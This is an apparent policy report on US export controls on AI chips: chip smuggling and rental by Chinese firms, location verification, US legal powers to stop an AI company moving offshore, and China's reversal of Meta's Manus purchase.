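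An earlier paper by Grunewald and Fist for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's grey-market calculation builds on that paper, so the two estimates aren't independent. A mismatch in trade records is a separate hint of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

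Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the publicly alleged total. In the larger, US prosecutors charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that sent many of them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed, which says it complies with export law, is under criminal investigation in the United States, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). No court has yet established what happened to the missing chips.

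Epoch AI's numbers put publicly alleged smuggling alone at a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. They don't support Nvidia's claim in October 2026, reported by Infobae, that the known diversion of controlled US products was "a drop in the ocean" next to the capacity China already had.

### Stockpiles and Chinese chips

A ban on new sales doesn't stop companies from using chips they already own. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, equivalent to around 220,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had accumulated enough Nvidia chips before the bans to keep training its models in China while its rivals went abroad.

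Chinese companies also stocked up on components. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed right beside the processor. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, got most of its supply from Korea. BIS restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, but the press had reported the plan six months earlier. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says this gave Huawei ample time to build a stockpile. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

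Huawei's output has grown quickly despite the controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and about 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026, but those chips would provide only as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship that year. Huawei's new Ascend 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the four-year-old H100.

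Memory is currently the main constraint on Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI thinks that output might stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations similarly projects that Huawei's computing power will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027.

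DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, about half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It plans to run models on them and has no current plans to use them for training, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI explains that Chinese developers generally prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented.

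| Source of computing power | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's planned rental in Malaysia | 2026 | about 82,000 |
| H20s bought before the restriction | 2024 to April 2025 | about 220,000 |
| Smuggled chips | to end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Huawei's production | 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's production, for comparison | 2026 | 23 million |

The rental figure covers only one deal. No comparable estimate exists for all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be the largest gap in the evidence.

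### What the controls cost Chinese developers

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI. The shares count chips by location, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia doesn't count towards China's. Chinese developers can therefore use somewhat more computing power than China's 10 percent.

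Chinese AI companies still complain of chip shortages. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek has called its limited access to chips a significant impediment. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, which left little for research. Companies have an interest in exaggerating these shortages, because doing so makes their models look more impressive and may win them state support. But the shortages are probably real, since companies with plenty of chips at home would have little reason to send engineers to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives.

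The controls have affected China's models less than its computing power. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones. Many open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. Both predate most of the models released in 2026.

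The seven-month gap is smaller than the difference in chips would suggest. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it takes a little over two years to grow sevenfold, roughly the ratio between the American and Chinese shares. The comparison is crude, because several American developers share their country's computing power and use much of it to serve customers. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers have found ways to make up for much of their disadvantage.

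### Why a short lag doesn't show that the controls failed

China is seven months behind the United States, but nobody knows how far behind it would have been without the controls, so the size of the gap does not show whether they have achieved much. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers might have been level with American ones, or ahead. The gap might also have been seven months anyway, if it mostly reflects a later start.

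Some of the catching up doesn't depend on owning many chips. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. They can also learn from published methods, or just from seeing that something works. DeepSeek released R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, only four months after OpenAI introduced that approach with o1. Chip controls do little to prevent such imitation, and it gets easier the more American developers reveal.

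The controls also kept changing. Nvidia could sell the H20 in China from 2024 until Washington restricted it in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. China approved imports of more than 400,000 of them in January 2026, according to The Decoder. In May the United States approved sales to ten major Chinese firms, but those deals stalled awaiting clearance from Beijing, Forkast reported. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that Washington sent mixed signals early in the year by reopening H200 sales just as Congress was considering limits on remote access.

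This history makes it hard to say which policy produced the lag. China is also responsible for some of the shortage, because Beijing wants domestic data centres to favour Chinese chips. If a Chinese company can't get an H200 in late 2026, Chinese policy may be as much the reason as US policy.

### The argument from efficiency

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 convinced many people that chip controls had become pointless. The company had found several ways to train and run models with less computing power, and it offered R1 at about 4 percent of the price OpenAI charged for o1. In their view, restrictions push Chinese engineers to write better algorithms, which make large numbers of chips unnecessary.

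Rhodium Group replies that efficiency complements computing power rather than replacing it. If one developer has a million chips and another has 100,000, a method that halves the computation needed for a given result lets the first do what used to take two million chips and the second what used to take 200,000. Both gain, but the ratio between them is still ten to one. Because DeepSeek published its weights and a detailed description of its methods, its better-equipped rivals could use the same improvements to build larger models.

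The reply is convincing for the race between the United States and China, but less reassuring for a government that wants to prevent a particular danger, such as a model that can help someone build a biological weapon. If that ability takes 400,000 chips today and 100,000 after two such improvements, the developer with 100,000 chips will then have enough, even if the better-equipped developer is still ahead. Chip controls can therefore only delay developers from reaching a fixed level of danger, unless the government keeps lowering the amount of computing power it allows.

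### Checking where a chip is

Most smuggled chips first enter some country legally, so an inspector would want to know whether they are still there. The most discussed way to check is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, so that another machine can't easily answer in its place.

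The server then measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and this one has to go there and back. If a reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most

0.002 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 200 km away

A server in Singapore could easily confirm that a chip was still in nearby Johor by timing how long the chip took to reply. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

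Indirect cables and busy networks can slow a reply, but nothing can make the signal arrive faster than physics allows. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, though a nearby chip can also reply slowly. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The method is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China but can fail near a border. A chip within 200 kilometres of a server in Hanoi might be in Vietnam or southern China, and narrowing that down would take more servers.

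Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses this method. Chinascope reports that it is about as accurate as ordinary internet location services, which usually get the country right but can be well off about the city. The location check was optional at first, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips so far, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million in 2026 alone. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but hasn't said what it will do to customers who refuse to cooperate.

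Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* would also have accepted on-site audits or certifications from US companies in place of location signals.

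The chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

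Even perfect location checks couldn't switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country. They also wouldn't reveal who is using it, so they wouldn't have flagged Alibaba's use of rented servers in Malaysia. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would come closer to controlling how people use the chips, although a host country might not want its data centres to depend on an American licence.

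### What carries over to a developer that leaves

A US developer that moved abroad against its government's wishes could not rely on smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that all the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 provided about as much computing power as a single US developer, xAI, had at the time. That is only a little over half of what one American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, holds now, if Epoch AI's comparison of that site with a Chinese one is right. Smugglers took years to deliver those chips and spread them among many buyers. A frontier developer would need more chips, in a few places, and would have to replace them every couple of years.

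Huawei's chips would not make up the shortfall either. Chinese customers already want more of them than Huawei can make, and, according to Mondaq, BIS has warned companies that using Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules. A developer trying to get beyond US reach might ignore the warning, but its foreign suppliers and cloud providers probably wouldn't.

Renting and stockpiling are more promising for such a developer, because both worked for Chinese companies while they were legal. US companies can still place chips abroad quite freely. If Congress took a year to debate limits on offshore training, a developer could use that time to fill foreign data centres with chips, much as Huawei used its six months' notice to stock up on memory. Those chips might be enough for several large training runs before they fell too far behind newer ones.

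The data centres would be hard to hide. A million H100s need well over a gigawatt of power, plus substations and rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and chip supply data that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts. Epoch AI could tell from the images alone which building was running, partly because the cooling fans were visibly turning. If outside researchers can do this in China, the US government could find a much larger site in Malaysia or the Gulf, though it would need the host government's help to inspect it or shut it down.

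## US powers to stop an AI company from moving out

A US developer can already install chips in Norway without a licence, and in Malaysia if its supplier files monthly reports. To put itself beyond the US government's reach, it would have to move much more than chips. Redwood Research argues from five premises that the president could use his existing powers to stop such a move.

1. Moving chips out of the country is an export, and the president can forbid exports.
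2. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most US sanctions, lets him block the transactions that a move would require.
3. A company could not move in secret.
4. A company that abandoned its American assets would lose its lead.
5. A president would want to stop it.

The legal premises are well supported for chips and money but less so for model weights. The argument also applies much better to a company that leaves all at once than to one that shifts its work abroad over several years.

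### Chips as exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States, so no sale is required. A developer that shipped its own servers to Rotterdam would be exporting them. Redwood Research cites the restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei as a precedent, but Huawei was a foreign buyer. Using export controls to keep an American company's own equipment in the country would be new, though nothing in the definition prevents it.

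The president would first have to change the current rules, but could do so quickly. BIS released its November 2026 rule three days before it took effect. Shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale. Under similar terms, a departing company might get a few shiploads out, but not millions of chips.

The company would also struggle in court, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the judicial review that federal agencies normally face. The company could argue that BIS had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but not simply that the decision was unreasonable.

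### What IEEPA allows

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) matters most if a company plans to leave its chips behind. After declaring an emergency under the act, the president can freeze property or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Redwood Research points out that almost any move abroad would involve such transactions.

This condition is easy to meet. A company moving to Abu Dhabi would have to rent offices from a local landlord, open accounts, and transfer assets to a foreign subsidiary. Being American doesn't exempt a company. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to lift a freeze on the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, reasoning that IEEPA covers property held by a US corporation if foreigners have a beneficial interest in it.

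The emergency condition looks harder to meet. The president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US security, foreign policy or the economy, and the source of that threat must lie wholly or substantially outside the United States. If a San Francisco company decides there to move abroad, the source is arguably inside the United States.

Precedent favours the government. The statute behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lapsed in 2001, and until 2018 presidents kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). George W. Bush's declaration of August 2001 identified the threat as foreign parties' unrestricted access to American goods and technology. A president could say almost the same about a departing AI developer, and courts have been very reluctant to second-guess such declarations. Wilful violations of IEEPA carry up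 to 20 years in prison.

#### The tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. Redwood Research distinguishes the ruling in a footnote, on the grounds that tariffs are taxes, whereas stopping a departure would be an outright restriction. The statute supports this distinction, since it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions and never mentions taxes or duties.

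Three of the six justices in the ruling's majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic and political importance. A majority of the Court did not adopt that reasoning, but an order forbidding all AI companies to move their headquarters would be more open to challenge on that ground than an order blocking one company's payments to an Emirati landlord.

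#### The exemption for information

Redwood Research includes model weights among the things the president could block under IEEPA, but this is the least secure part of its legal case. Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using the statute to restrict, even indirectly, the export of "information or informational materials", and it later added that the exemption applies regardless of format. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

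Weights are a file of numbers, so a company would have a serious argument that they are information. The government could reply that weights work more like a machine than a film or a book. The Treasury's Iran sanctions already deny the exemption to exports of software subject to the EAR. No court seems to have decided whether the exemption covers weights.

The exemption has an exception for items controlled under certain export-control provisions, so a specific export control on weights might also strengthen the government's position under IEEPA. But the exception refers to sections of a 1979 statute that Congress has since repealed, which would add to the legal dispute.

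### Secrecy, lost assets and political will

A secret departure is hard to imagine because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate. Redwood Research also notes that smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand. Banks, shippers and cloud providers that knowingly helped would risk prosecution too, so the company would have to do almost everything alone.

Model weights are again the exception, because someone can send a copy abroad overnight. Redwood Research replies that a highly capable model would look suspicious if it appeared abroad without a long training run. That might help prosecutors afterwards, but it wouldn't recover the weights.

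A company that escaped with its weights would probably not keep its lead for long. It would have one good model, no American investors or banks, and great difficulty buying chips to train the next one. If the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months, a lead based on a single set of weights wears off quickly. Redwood Research allows one exception, a company already extremely far ahead of everyone else.

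Redwood Research expects Washington to act even if a frontier developer moved to an allied country, perhaps by prosecuting the company's leaders and denying the company US cloud services, without acting against the host government. This prediction about political will is harder to check. Redwood Research compares such a departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and notes that the Pentagon threatened to cut Anthropic off from defence contracts over a mere dispute about terms of use. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative".

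A government would probably be most willing to stop an AI company from leaving when the company most wanted to go. Restrictions on frontier training give developers more reason to move, and a government that imposed them because it feared the results would have an extra reason to stop developers from continuing elsewhere.

Blocking a departure is also easier than nationalising the company. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, whereas Congress has already delegated the power to control exports and foreign transactions.

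### Objections to the argument

A company could move its legal seat to Dublin and keep renting data centres in Ohio. Redwood Research argues that the US government could still reach such a company through its cloud providers. This is right for training, because a US law on training runs would cover the machines in Ohio whoever rented them. The company might still avoid duties that apply only to US companies, unless Congress wrote the law to prevent it.

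Under a 2004 tax law, a US company that reorganizes under a new foreign parent generally remains American for tax purposes if its former shareholders own at least 80 percent of the parent. An AI law could likewise keep treating a company as American after such a move. If the company were sold to a foreign buyer, the president could block the sale on national security grounds, as Donald Trump did in 2018 when Broadcom, then based in Singapore, tried to buy the American chip designer Qualcomm.

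Redwood Research claims that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. In late 2026, that is too strong as a general statement about model weights. Holland & Knight reports that the November rule removed the only export control specific to weights. Laws against stealing trade secrets don't prohibit the move either, because a company can't steal its own secrets. BIS could write a new control within days, but the company could send a copy of the weights abroad before it took effect.

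The government also gains little from holding on to today's chips if developers replace them every few years. It would need to control where the replacements go. Redwood Research replies that the replacements depend on the United States too, because the foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. This argument holds for a company that has openly broken with Washington, since BIS could order suppliers to stop selling to it, but not for a company in good standing that has its new chips delivered abroad.

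Finally, recent US administrations have often been keen to sell chips abroad. In January 2026, BIS made an exception for some sales to China, covering chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register, 2026). In exchange, the US government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). An administration that allows these sales to its main rival for a share of the revenue seems unlikely to stop a company from moving to Canada.

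The essay concedes that allowing chip sales abroad is weak evidence of a more permissive government, but argues that a company's move offshore differs in important ways. Chip sales earn money for American companies and can make other countries dependent on American technology. Washington can also halt them later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back.

These are good reasons to expect resistance, but they don't rule out a deal. The same government took a 10 percent stake in Intel, and it might let a developer leave in exchange for shares or a promise to keep half its data centres in the United States.

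### Leaving slowly

Redwood Research mostly considers a sudden departure that brings weeks of front-page coverage and puts the president under pressure to act. But a developer could also move gradually, keeping its headquarters in California and building each new data centre abroad. Each project would be an ordinary investment, and BIS officially supports the spread of American technology around the world.

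Such a shift could go quickly because the industry is growing so fast. The computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold per year. Suppose a developer's purchases follow that rate and it never retires a chip. Measured in units of last year's purchases, it has

installed so far: 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … ≈ 1.67

bought over the next two years: 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75

1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 8.75) ≈ 0.16

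If the developer put all its new computing power abroad, about five-sixths of its total would be outside the United States after two years, even if it moved no existing chips. The government could still fine the parent company, but it could no longer count on being able to stop most of the developer's machines from leaving the country if relations worsened.

Redwood Research expects the US government to resist even gradual moves offshore. It bases this partly on a Biden administration rule that would have limited how much computing power companies could place abroad, but that rule no longer exists.

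### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted destinations and companies. It listed 18 trusted destinations besides the United States, including Britain, Japan, Norway and Taiwan, but not Israel, Poland, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates.

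A company based in a listed country could apply to become a "universal validated end user". After BIS had vetted it once, the company could send chips to its own data centres in most countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to accept limits on where it put its computing power.

The limits required a company to keep at least half of its chips at home. According to the text published by BIS, they also allowed at most 7 percent in any one country outside the trusted list, though people often describe the 7 percent limit as applying to every foreign country. For a US company with one million identical chips, the limits were as follows.

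| Location | Share | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 |
| All foreign countries together | at most 50% | at most 500,000 |
| All countries outside the trusted list | at most 25% | at most 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the trusted list | at most 7% | at most 70,000 |

The company could have put all 500,000 of its foreign chips in Norway. To place 250,000 outside the trusted list, it would have needed at least four countries, for example three with 70,000 each and a fourth with 40,000. It could not have placed any in arms-embargoed countries such as China.

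BIS measured the shares in TPP, so newer chips counted for more. A B300 counted about 3.4 times as much as an H100. If the million chips had been split evenly between H100s and B300s, the B300s would have made up about 77 percent of the total TPP, and the company couldn't have put all of them abroad.

The limits also counted chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries *owned*, so a developer that rented all its chips would have had no share to calculate. The rule would have affected it through the cloud company, which had to keep half of its own computing power in the United States.

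A larger gap was that the limits bound only companies that took the special status. Under a separate exception, a US company could generally receive chips in a trusted country without that status. On that reading, a developer could have put most of its computing power abroad without the status, if it built only in trusted countries such as Norway and Britain. It would have needed the status mainly to expand in countries such as Malaysia or the UAE.

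BIS would have had a good view of gradual offshoring by companies that did take the status, because they had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and report twice a year on the chips at each site. BIS could punish violations by revoking the status or refusing further chips.

#### The control on training and weights

Seventy thousand H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, enough for a very large model, in about 42 days. The share limits alone would therefore not have kept frontier training out of the UAE.

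BIS separately barred validated companies from training the most advanced models outside the trusted countries without permission, even in their own data centres. They could still run models for customers there, and could adapt an existing model if this used no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training. This rule came closer than any other US rule to determining where American companies may do frontier AI research.

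The rule also put model weights under export control, in a new category called 4E091. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (Mince, 2025) describes the targets as the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10^26 training operations. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence or an exception, and BIS would have presumed denial for recipients headquartered outside the trusted countries.

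The control also applied to models trained abroad. A new foreign direct product rule made weights subject to US export law if they were produced in a foreign data centre with controlled chips. A model trained on H100s in Johor would have been covered even if no American had worked on it. This went considerably further than controlling the chips, because the United States was claiming jurisdiction over what people made with them.

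But the control had limits that a departing company could have used. BIS exempted open-weight models, and the rule didn't prevent anyone from publishing weights. A company determined to leave could have published its weights and downloaded them in its new country, though all its rivals could have downloaded them too. The control also didn't apply to models trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best open-weight model. As open models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones.

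The rule would also have done little to stop a move to an ally. An exception let companies headquartered in trusted countries receive weights if they met certain security standards. A developer that moved its headquarters to London could have used this exception, while one that moved to Abu Dhabi would have faced the presumption of denial.

#### A rule that nobody enforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule. According to BIS, its head, Jeffery Kessler, told staff not to enforce the rule and rejected the Biden administration's AI policies as "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

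The rule then remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release announcing the change itself legally counted as a rule.

BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, stating that it "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A government that wants to cap offshoring now has to write a new rule, though it can use the rescinded one as a detailed draft.

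This doesn't show whether the limits would have worked, because companies never had to decide whether the status was worth its conditions, and BIS never had to check where their chips were.

### How US law reaches foreign subsidiaries

A US company that builds abroad usually works through a subsidiary incorporated in the host country. That subsidiary is legally a foreign company, so a US statute that binds "US persons" may not cover it. US sanctions offer two ways to reach these subsidiaries.

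The US embargo on Cuba binds a Spanish subsidiary of an American hotel group, and the Treasury can penalise the subsidiary directly.

In 2012, Congress passed a law that bars foreign companies owned or controlled by a US person from knowingly doing business with Iran that their US parent couldn't do. If a subsidiary breaks the rule, the US parent pays the civil penalty. A company counts as owned or controlled if the US person holds at least half of its equity, holds a majority of the seats on its board, or otherwise controls its decisions.

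In 2020, Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, paid the US Treasury about $4.1 million because its Turkish subsidiary had sold cutting tools to a distributor, knowing that they would go on to Iran. The tools were worth less than $400,000.

The Iranian model is easier to enforce because the parent and its money are in the United States. But it works only if the parent can make the subsidiary obey, and a host country can interfere with that. In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, an American maker of truck trailers, to have its French subsidiary cancel a sale of trailers destined for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in Paris. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run the subsidiary, and the trailers were delivered.

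### Outbound investment

The United States has also begun to regulate American investment abroad. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 covers investments by US persons in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. Treasury issued the rule under IEEPA, based on an emergency that President Biden declared in 2023.

The rule sets computing thresholds for AI like those in proposals to regulate frontier developers. A US person may not make a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the model is trained mainly on biological sequence data. The investor must notify the Treasury if the model is trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule also restricts investment in some systems because of their purpose, such as military use, regardless of how much computation they need.

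A US parent company must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a foreign entity it controls from making an investment that the parent is barred from making itself. Control generally means holding more than half of the votes, either among shareholders or on the board.

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which it attached to the annual defence act. The statute extends the restrictions to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under the Maduro government, and adds hypersonic and high-performance computing technology to the technologies covered. It gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations.

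### Holding a subsidiary to a limit on AI research

Neither the US rules on Cuba and Iran nor the rules on outbound investment could currently stop an American developer's Malaysian subsidiary from starting a training run that US law forbids at home. The Cuba and Iran rules cover dealings with those two countries. The outbound rules cover investment in a short list of rival countries, so they might stop the developer from opening a laboratory in Shanghai but not in Malaysia.

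Congress could bar US developers, and every company they own or control, from training a model above a certain size anywhere in the world without approval. The Iran sanctions rules and the outbound investment rule do not do this, but both would help in drafting such a law. The Iran rules supply a tested definition of control and a way to penalize the parent company. The outbound rule shows how to define covered models by the number of computing operations used to train them. After *Morrison*, Congress would need to state plainly that the law applies abroad.

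A president might try to impose a similar limit on research under IEEPA without Congress, since a foreign subsidiary is a foreign party with an interest in the transactions. But a general limit on research is very different from blocking payments or trade. It would raise legal questions under IEEPA's emergency condition, its exemption for information, and the major questions doctrine.

The US could also restrict a subsidiary through its chip supply, which depends less on having jurisdiction over it. Under the Diffusion Rule, a validated company got easier access to chips but had to accept training restrictions that bound "all subsidiary and parent entities". Even validated foreign companies had to follow the outbound investment rules as if they were American, according to BIS. A future rule could impose a domestic research limit in the same way. The subsidiary would comply for as long as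 it needed new American-controlled chips more than it wanted the forbidden training run.

A developer could evade the ownership thresholds under any of these approaches. It could cut its stake in the Malaysian company to 30 percent, give up its board seats and license its weights to the new owners. Under the Iran rules, the Treasury would then have to show that the developer still controlled the company in practice. If the Treasury couldn't, the government would be dealing with a foreign developer that had an American shareholder and a highly capable model. The government could have restricted the transfer of that model if it had kept its export control on weights.

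## China's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

The United States has never had to stop a frontier developer from leaving, so nobody knows how well its powers to do so would work. China has attempted the harder task of acting against an AI company that had already left. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December. Four months later Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal, and they did.

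Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. It isn't a frontier developer. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Manus has no large model of its own and that its business is getting more out of existing ones, according to *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. China had lost a product and a team of engineers, rather than the weights of a leading model or a large stock of chips.

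### How Manus left

Xiao Hong's company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, dates from 2022. Its engineers built the early version of Manus. A sister company in Singapore followed in about 2023, according to a paper on the case by a Chinese disputes lawyer in the legal guide Chambers. Manus launched in March 2025 and within weeks raised US$75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

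The US government was the first to object. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* recounts that the US Treasury, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, looked into the deal because of Manus's links to China. American lawyers argued that the restrictions didn't apply because Manus's parent company was in the Cayman Islands and its data was outside China. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore.

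Critics call it "Singapore-washing" when a Chinese start-up moves to Singapore so that American investors and regulators will stop treating it as Chinese. An American rule meant to keep US money out of Chinese AI gave Manus a reason to make such a move. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) says investors may require key staff to leave China and the company to stop serving Chinese customers, for instance by blocking Chinese internet addresses and removing the Chinese-language interface. These steps reassure US officials, but Chinese officials can see them as evidence that a company is stripping technology out of the country.

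Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025. The companies never disclosed the price, but press estimates ranged from US$2 billion to US$2.5 billion. By then Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

### The order of 27 April

On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale complied with laws including those on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. In late March the foreign press reported that the authorities had barred some Manus executives from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, issued a one-sentence statement prohibiting the investment and telling the parties to revoke the deal. The NDRC gave no reasons and cited no specific law.

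Lawyers inferred the decision's legal basis from the office that issued it, which runs China's security reviews of foreign investment. The office's powers come from the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says this was the first time China had used the Measures to undo a completed deal.

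The measures cover foreign investment *in China*, but Meta appeared to be buying a Singaporean company. Chambers reconstructs how the regulators could have applied the measures to the deal anyway.

1. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in the country whether a foreigner makes it "directly or indirectly".
2. The 2021 measures require a review when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in a sensitive field, such as important information technology.
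3. Engineers in Beijing developed Manus, and the same team and product then moved to Singapore. By buying the Singaporean company, Meta indirectly took control of a project with its roots in China.
4. If an investment threatens national security, the office can prohibit it. If the investor has already completed it, the office can make the parties dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier position.

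The third step is the weakest. It bases today's jurisdiction on work that engineers once did in China, and it sets no date after which a company stops being Chinese. Chambers, which is broadly sympathetic to the decision, concedes that nobody can say in advance how much connection to China is enough. Meta couldn't have tested the point in a Chinese court, because security review decisions are final under Chinese law.

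#### What "project" means

Law-firm commentary and Chambers both emphasize that the order refers to a Manus "project" and names no legal entity. O'Melveny takes this as a sign that regulators were looking past corporate formalities to the underlying Chinese business. The wording would have been useful to the NDRC because a project can include the code, the team and the product, whichever company holds them. Naming the Singaporean company would have meant claiming power over a foreign firm's shares, and naming the Beijing company would have allowed Meta to reply that it had bought a different one.

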